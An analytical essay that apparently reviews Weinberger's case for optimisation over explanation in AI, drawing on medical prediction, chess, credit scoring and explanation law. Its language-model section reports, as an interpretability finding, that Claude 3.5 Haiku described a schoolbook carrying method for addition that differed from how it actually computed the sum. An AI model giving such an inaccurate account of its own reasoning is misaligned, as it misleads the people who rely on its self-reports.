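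Other researchers have found the same thing. *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (2024) cites the Google supplement and a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, who found no evidence across 282 comparisons that the newer methods beat logistic regression in clinical prediction. *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation* (Kodialam, Boiarsky and colleagues, 2020) reports that deep models often struggled to match linear ones on insurance claims. The researchers got better results by first training a deep network to imitate a linear model and then letting it improve from there. The deep network did find something extra, but it was adding to a readable model that already worked well.

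The AUC can also make a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare, and only 2.3 per cent of the hospital stays in the Google study ended in death. Edieal Pinker recommended a "less hype-able" measure that depends on how many of the model's alarms are correct. When the Google team recalculated its results this way, the estimates for deep learning were still higher, but the test sets were too small for firm comparisons.

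Rajkomar and colleagues also tried to show what lay behind a prediction. Their example was a woman with metastatic breast cancer whose record held 175,639 pieces of data. A day after she was admitted, the networks estimated her risk of dying in hospital at 19.9 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent from the regression. She died ten days after admission. The items highlighted in her record were fluid and infection around the lungs, antibiotics, a chest tube and a nurse's note about pressure ulcers, all of which any doctor would recognise as bad signs.

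The highlights in the picture show what simpler models gave weight to. In an appendix to an earlier version, *Scalable and accurate deep learning for electronic health records* (2018), the researchers explain that they retrained these models for the picture, each on a single type of data, and that the models performed differently from the full system. The highlights are therefore some evidence about the full system's reasons, but they don't establish that those reasons were ordinary.

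More recently, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model built like a language model on data from about 400,000 people in Britain and used it to predict more than 1,000 diseases. Its average AUC was about 0.76 in Britain and fell to 0.67 when they tested it on 1.9 million Danes. One model can now cover a wide range of diseases, but its predictions for a given disease are still far from certain.

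### AlphaGo's alien style

Games are a better place to look for knowledge that people lack, because anyone can check who won. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. A later version started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and then beat the earlier one a hundred games to none. Some experts called its style "alien", and Weinberger asks whether that might be literally true.

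Weinberger's own example, the rule of thumb about playing cautiously once the chance of winning reaches 70 per cent, suggests instead that people can understand what the machine found. AlphaGo's developers trained it to maximise its chance of winning, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. A player with that goal and a comfortable lead should give up points to avoid risks. People can therefore explain the caution from the goal, without examining the network's weights.

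Human players have also learned from the machines. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook people, the professionals played better and tried more moves that nobody had played before. Some of this change may come from memorised openings, which a player can copy without understanding.

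### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether people can understand what a machine has found. They took AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that taught itself chess, and tried to extract ideas from it that human players did not have.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared these lists along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along weaker lines. They looked for candidate concepts, each defined as a direction in the space of these numbers along which the preferred line scored higher, using as few of the numbers as possible.

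They then discarded most of the candidate concepts. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system without it chose better moves after training on examples. It also had to be new, which they judged by whether AlphaZero's games captured it better than human games did. For each remaining concept, they made puzzles from positions that showed it clearly.

Four grandmasters took part, among them the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title the following year. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles per round, and together they got 13 of 52 right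 before studying AlphaZero's calculations and 24 of 52 afterwards.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, lets a black pawn chase it away, and only then retreats it to the good square. The pawn's advance leaves a weakness near Black's king, which justifies the apparently wasted move. In one continuation, White can even sacrifice the queen. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called it clever and explained why in ordinary chess terms. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

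The evidence is encouraging but thin. There was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice, easier puzzles in the last round or familiarity with AlphaZero's style of play. At least one concept, which involved valuing space above material, did not get across, and a player who had found the right move before the lesson missed one after it. The success of Schut and colleagues does show that people can understand some ideas that seem alien to them. But they searched only for simple directions and kept only teachable ones, so their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught.

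### Reading a language model

Large language models are much bigger than AlphaZero, and researchers can so far understand only parts of how they work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how its internal features affected one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a step that represented Texas, and replacing it with California changed the answer to Sacramento. When the model added two-digit numbers, one pathway estimated the total and another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, it gave the method taught in schools, carrying the one. The researchers' method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a fraction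 of the computation.

### An opaque process and an opaque result

Weinberger tends to treat how an inexplicable model reached a result and what the result is as a single mystery, but the two are separate in a recent example from mathematics. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) explains the result: for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, quantum computers can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

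Nobody can trace how the model's weights produced that proof. But Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that experts have gone through the proof and understood it. A program called Lean has also checked it.

Conversely, people can understand a program's procedure completely but be unable to read through its result. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used a program to settle a question about colouring whole numbers. The program worked through an enormous number of cases by explicit rules, and its proof takes up 200 terabytes, so nobody will ever read it.

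A proof contains the reasons for believing it, so once experts have followed it, how it was found no longer matters. A chess move comes with less explanation, but a strong player can work through the replies and see why it is good. Deep Patient outputs only a probability, which contains no reasons to examine. You can judge it by the model's record with other patients or try to find out what in the model produced it. That is why the opacity of the process matters so much more in medicine than in mathematics. The opacity need not be permanent, since researchers could look for the pattern behind the number, state it and test it on patients whose data wasn't used in training.

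## Self-driving cars and credit scores: when should a system have to explain itself?

A hospital can check how often Deep Patient's predictions come true, even if nobody can explain them. Weinberger thinks we could likewise govern many opaque systems by their results. His view suits self-driving cars well, but it is much harder to defend for credit scoring.

### Governing by results

Weinberger made the proposal in January 2018 in a Wired article, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*. A longer version is titled *Optimization over Explanation*, a title he reused for the coda to the book's second chapter. He argues that insisting on explanations will force developers to simplify their systems until people can follow them, which will make the systems worse. Instead, he thinks democratic bodies should decide what a system must optimise (which results it should maximise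 or minimise) and what limits it must respect. The public would then see the results, and no-fault insurance would compensate victims without anyone first having to establish who or what was to blame.

With self-driving cars, for example, society would have to decide how much speed to give up for safety. Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* points out that people can make that decision without knowing how a neural network works.

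Suppose that 37,000 people a year die on American roads and that self-driving cars would cut this by about 86 per cent, to 5,000. Some of the remaining crashes might be ones that no human driver would have caused and no engineer could explain. If the law kept the cars off the road until engineers could explain every crash, 32,000 more people would die for each year of delay. The example is imaginary, but its scale is realistic. Nearly 40,000 Americans died in traffic accidents in 2024, and an 80 per cent cut would save more than 31,000 lives a year, according to The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*.

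Weinberger himself worries about who the 5,000 are. If road deaths in a poor district rose from 50 a year to 150 because the cars handled its worn road markings badly, the national total could still be 5,000, and the system would have hit its target. Under the proposal, the remedy would be another limit, such as a rule that no district's risk may rise. In an interview with Mind Tools, Weinberger gives a similar example about buses. A city asks a machine learning system only for the most efficient routes, and the system meets that goal by cutting stops in the poorer parts of town.

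Limits only help if somebody thinks of them in time. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, an earlier and more cautious paper that Weinberger helped to write, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) compared three ways to hold a system to account: explanation, mathematical guarantees about its behaviour, and statistics about its results. They think statistics work best when we can say exactly what counts as a good outcome, are willing to compensate people for harm without asking who was at fault, and can wait for some bad outcomes to happen so that we can count them. Statistics can't show who was to blame for a particular decision.

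The group recommended that, for the time being, AI systems be held to the same legal standards of explanation as people, which vary a lot. An American judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury explain its verdict. A manufacturer has to pay for injuries from a badly designed product whatever its reasons for the design, which is close to what Weinberger wants for self-driving cars.

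### A dangerous rule that improved the score

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is the best test of whether a system that hits its targets needs an explanation. Weinberger describes it as a neural network, but *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that researchers in the 1990s found the asthma rule in a different program. They were comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of data, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same thing.

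Testing the networks on past patients could not have exposed the rule, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A model that rated them as low-risk was right about them and scored better for it. Its predictions applied to patients who received the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know who would survive without it.

The researchers knew how to correct the asthma rule in the networks, but they still chose logistic regression over the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so looked safer than they were.

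Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a kind of model that people can read:

log-odds of death = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b is a baseline, each xᵢ is a fact such as the patient's age, and each fᵢ is a curve that turns the fact into risk points. The last sum covers ten pairs of facts that matter together, such as age and cancer. The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and one extra point multiplies them by about 2.7. A doctor can look at any curve separately and delete or redraw it.

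The asthma rule appeared again, and so did two similar rules that had gone unnoticed in the original study. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had entered every normal reading as zero.

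Weinberger could answer that published results would also have exposed the asthma rule. They would have done so only if someone had counted asthma patients separately, and only after some of those patients had died. A limit that protected asthma patients would have saved them, but only someone who already knew about the problem would have known to write it. This objection is weaker for cars, because a crash is obvious and engineers can do much of the testing with a safety driver on board.

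### Intellectual debt

Weinberger and his Berkman Klein colleague Jonathan Zittrain both use aspirin as an example but draw different lessons. In the page proof, Weinberger notes that people took it for thousands of years, at first as willow bark, before anyone knew why it worked. He thinks we will likewise accept advice from an opaque system if enough people who follow it do well.

In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), Zittrain describes using an answer before we have the theory behind it as taking on a debt. Aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody could explain how it worked until 1995. Zittrain accepts some of these debts, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for lack of an explanation. But he thinks machine learning will let us take on far more of them, in many more fields, and that they will be hard to keep track of.

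Without a theory, we can't tell where a system will fail. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image recognition program classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. We can't predict such errors from a good average score on ordinary photographs.

Systems can also affect one another. In 2011 a biologist noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking absurd prices for a book about flies. One always charged 99.83 per cent of the other's price, while the other charged 127.059 per cent of the first's, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.27. Starting from $50, the price would pass $1.7 million, the lower of the two prices the biologist saw, in 44 rounds. Each rule was simple and sensible enough on its own. This is a problem for Weinberger's proposal if regulators set targets for one system at a time,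 because each system could meet its target while the combination goes wrong.

Zittrain worries most about science. The companies with the most data may be satisfied with answers without a theory to explain them, and if they keep their data and models secret, academics who want to find the theory won't be able to look for it.

Zittrain also replies to Weinberger by name. He accepts that nature may contain relationships that we can predict but never reduce to an elegant formula. He worries that we will now build more such things ourselves, which only other AI systems can predict. He adds that when a theory stops working, we at least find out that something is wrong.

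As a remedy, Zittrain proposes keeping a public record of where we rely on unexplained answers, and depositing widely used data and algorithms where researchers can study them. Weinberger could accept both proposals. Published results would show how well a system works, and Zittrain's record would identify the cases where nobody yet knows why it works.

### Changing one fact at a time

People can also get some explanation from a system without understanding its workings. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. To find this out, you run the model again with one or more facts changed, looking for a small change that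 reverses the decision. The applicant can use the answer to understand the decision, contest it, or do better next time.

In the book, Weinberger gives the example of a machine learning system that rejects an insurance applicant. You resubmit the application with only the applicant's race changed. If the result changes, race affected it. He admits that this is a very minimal kind of explanation but thinks it is still useful.

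Changing a record to see how the prediction changes would have worked on the pneumonia networks. If researchers had added asthma to the record of a patient without it, the predicted risk should have gone down, and any doctor would have seen that something was wrong. With 46 facts, researchers could have tested each one, and even all 1,035 possible pairs. Deep Patient's records had 41,072 entries, which make more than 840 million pairs, so someone would have to choose which ones to test.

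The race test can also give false reassurance. If the insurer's model never receives the applicant's race, changing the applicant's race can't affect the decision. The model might still reject everyone from certain postcodes where most residents are Black. Andrew Jennings of FICO told Weinberger that US credit scorers may not use such stand-ins either. Weinberger's made-up example is a subscription to a magazine for the Amish. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that, to detect stand-ins, developers need to collect the information that the model must not use. Developers can then compare results between groups, so Weinberger's published statistics would reveal a problem that the counterfactual test misses.

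People can also make the opposite mistake. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that COMPAS may use only facts correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. An imitation can give nearly the same answers as the original for different reasons. A counterfactual test avoids this error because it uses the original program.

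Weinberger accepts the journalists' finding of bias and says bail may be a good place to hold off on machine learning, because people need evidence that the courts treat them fairly and an opaque system can't provide it. So he doesn't think good results are always enough.

### Does a readable model predict worse?

The case for putting optimisation before explanation depends on explainable systems performing worse. Weinberger's own evidence suggests that this may not be true of credit scoring, where FICO saw no significant gain from machine learning. He reports this fairly, then discusses the possibility that opaque models will sometimes be more accurate.

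Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks FICO's experience is typical. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income or the number of late payments, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. On a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. The team gained more from being able to read the results, which helped them find errors and false assumptions in the data. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

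She makes a similar comparison for COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate and leaves less room for mistakes. If clerks independently mistype 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

FICO provided another test in 2018, when it helped to organise a contest using data on home-equity loans. Contestants were supposed to build an opaque model and then explain it. In a 2019 article, *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin report that Rudin's team found deep neural networks and traditional statistical models differed in accuracy by less than 1 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The team therefore submitted a model that people could read in full,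 and it was as accurate as the best opaque one.

Sometimes there is a trade-off. The table compares AUCs from the paper by Caruana and colleagues. Their additive model is the one with separate curves. LogitBoost combines many small models into one that is hard to read.

| Prediction | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths, first data set | Logistic regression, 0.77 | Neural networks, 0.86 |
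| Pneumonia deaths, second data set | Additive model, 0.857 | LogitBoost, 0.849 |
| Readmission within 30 days | Additive model, 0.783 | LogitBoost, 0.784 |

The first row shows a large loss, but only against one of the simplest readable methods, and Caruana and colleagues did not try their newer model on that data. On the second data set, the old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so the additive model probably came close to them without clearly winning. Calling the readmission model readable is also generous, because it has 4,456 terms, although usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. On the hospital records from San Francisco and Chicago, a long logistic regression also came close to the neural networks.

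Rudin accepts that deep learning is much better with images, although she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so nobody can write a short list of rules about pixels that recognises a cyclist. A self-driving car depends on cameras and other sensors, so Weinberger is probably right that demanding full explanations would make the system worse. A credit score, by contrast, uses facts that already mean something to the applicant.

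*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the rule Rudin would like, under which nobody could use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. That would be very hard to prove, so in practice the rule would come close to a ban. A milder rule could require companies to try seriously to build an interpretable model and publish how it compares with the opaque one. That would fit well with Weinberger's proposal, because the public could see how much accuracy they would lose before deciding whether to insist on an explanation.

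Credit is also a bad fit for governing by results because a lender finds out whether the people it accepts repay their loans, but never whether the people it refuses would have. If it wrongly refuses a whole group, its published repayment record may still look excellent. Self-driving cars don't have this problem, since a regulator can count crashes whoever the victim is.

### What lenders must tell you

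Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant whom a US lender refuses has a right to the specific reasons, even if the lender has a good record or doesn't understand its own model. Jennings told Weinberger that the reasons must be ones the consumer can do something about, such as eight late credit card payments in the past year. The official commentary on the regulation requires less, and lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

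Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice took a different view in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that people in this position have a right to learn, in a form they can understand, which of their personal data were used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose it to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in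 secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers systems the act lists as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems until December 2027 at the latest.

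None of these laws requires anyone to trace a decision through the weights of a neural network. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expected this, pointing out that when we ask people for their reasons, we don't ask them to describe the signals between their neurons. A lender that can reliably find out which facts led to a refusal can therefore legally use an opaque model. Weinberger's fear that explanations would force developers to simplify everything applies to a much stronger requirement than the law imposes.

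### The plea for inexplicability

Weinberger has never opposed explanations as such. In 2019 he called transparency "a tool, not an end in itself" (Berkman Klein Center, *How Technology Affects Our Ideas*, 2019). In *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), he praises work on making models more interpretable as a powerful way to fight bias. He says you can support this research and still value the inexplicable, just as you can want to preserve the wilderness without opposing eco-friendly housing.

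Weinberger denies that inexplicability is a failure. Most of what happens to us has causes too complicated to trace. We can't say why those particular people were in the crosswalk with us this morning, or why a leaf landed exactly where it did. We call these events accidents and don't ask about them, though we do ask why a toilet won't flush. Weinberger thinks Western culture has treated explanation as proof of its right to control the world, with disastrous results. We might learn some humility from machine learning, because it often works where we can't explain why. He worries that we will miss this lesson if the public hears about inexplicability only as a problem for engineers to solve. But he concedes that some things are inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation yet.

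Weinberger is right about the leaf, and perhaps about some car crashes. A refused loan is different because the lender chose the model, and with this kind of data it could probably have chosen a readable one that predicted just as well. If the lender can't tell the applicant why it refused, that is a failure it could have avoided.
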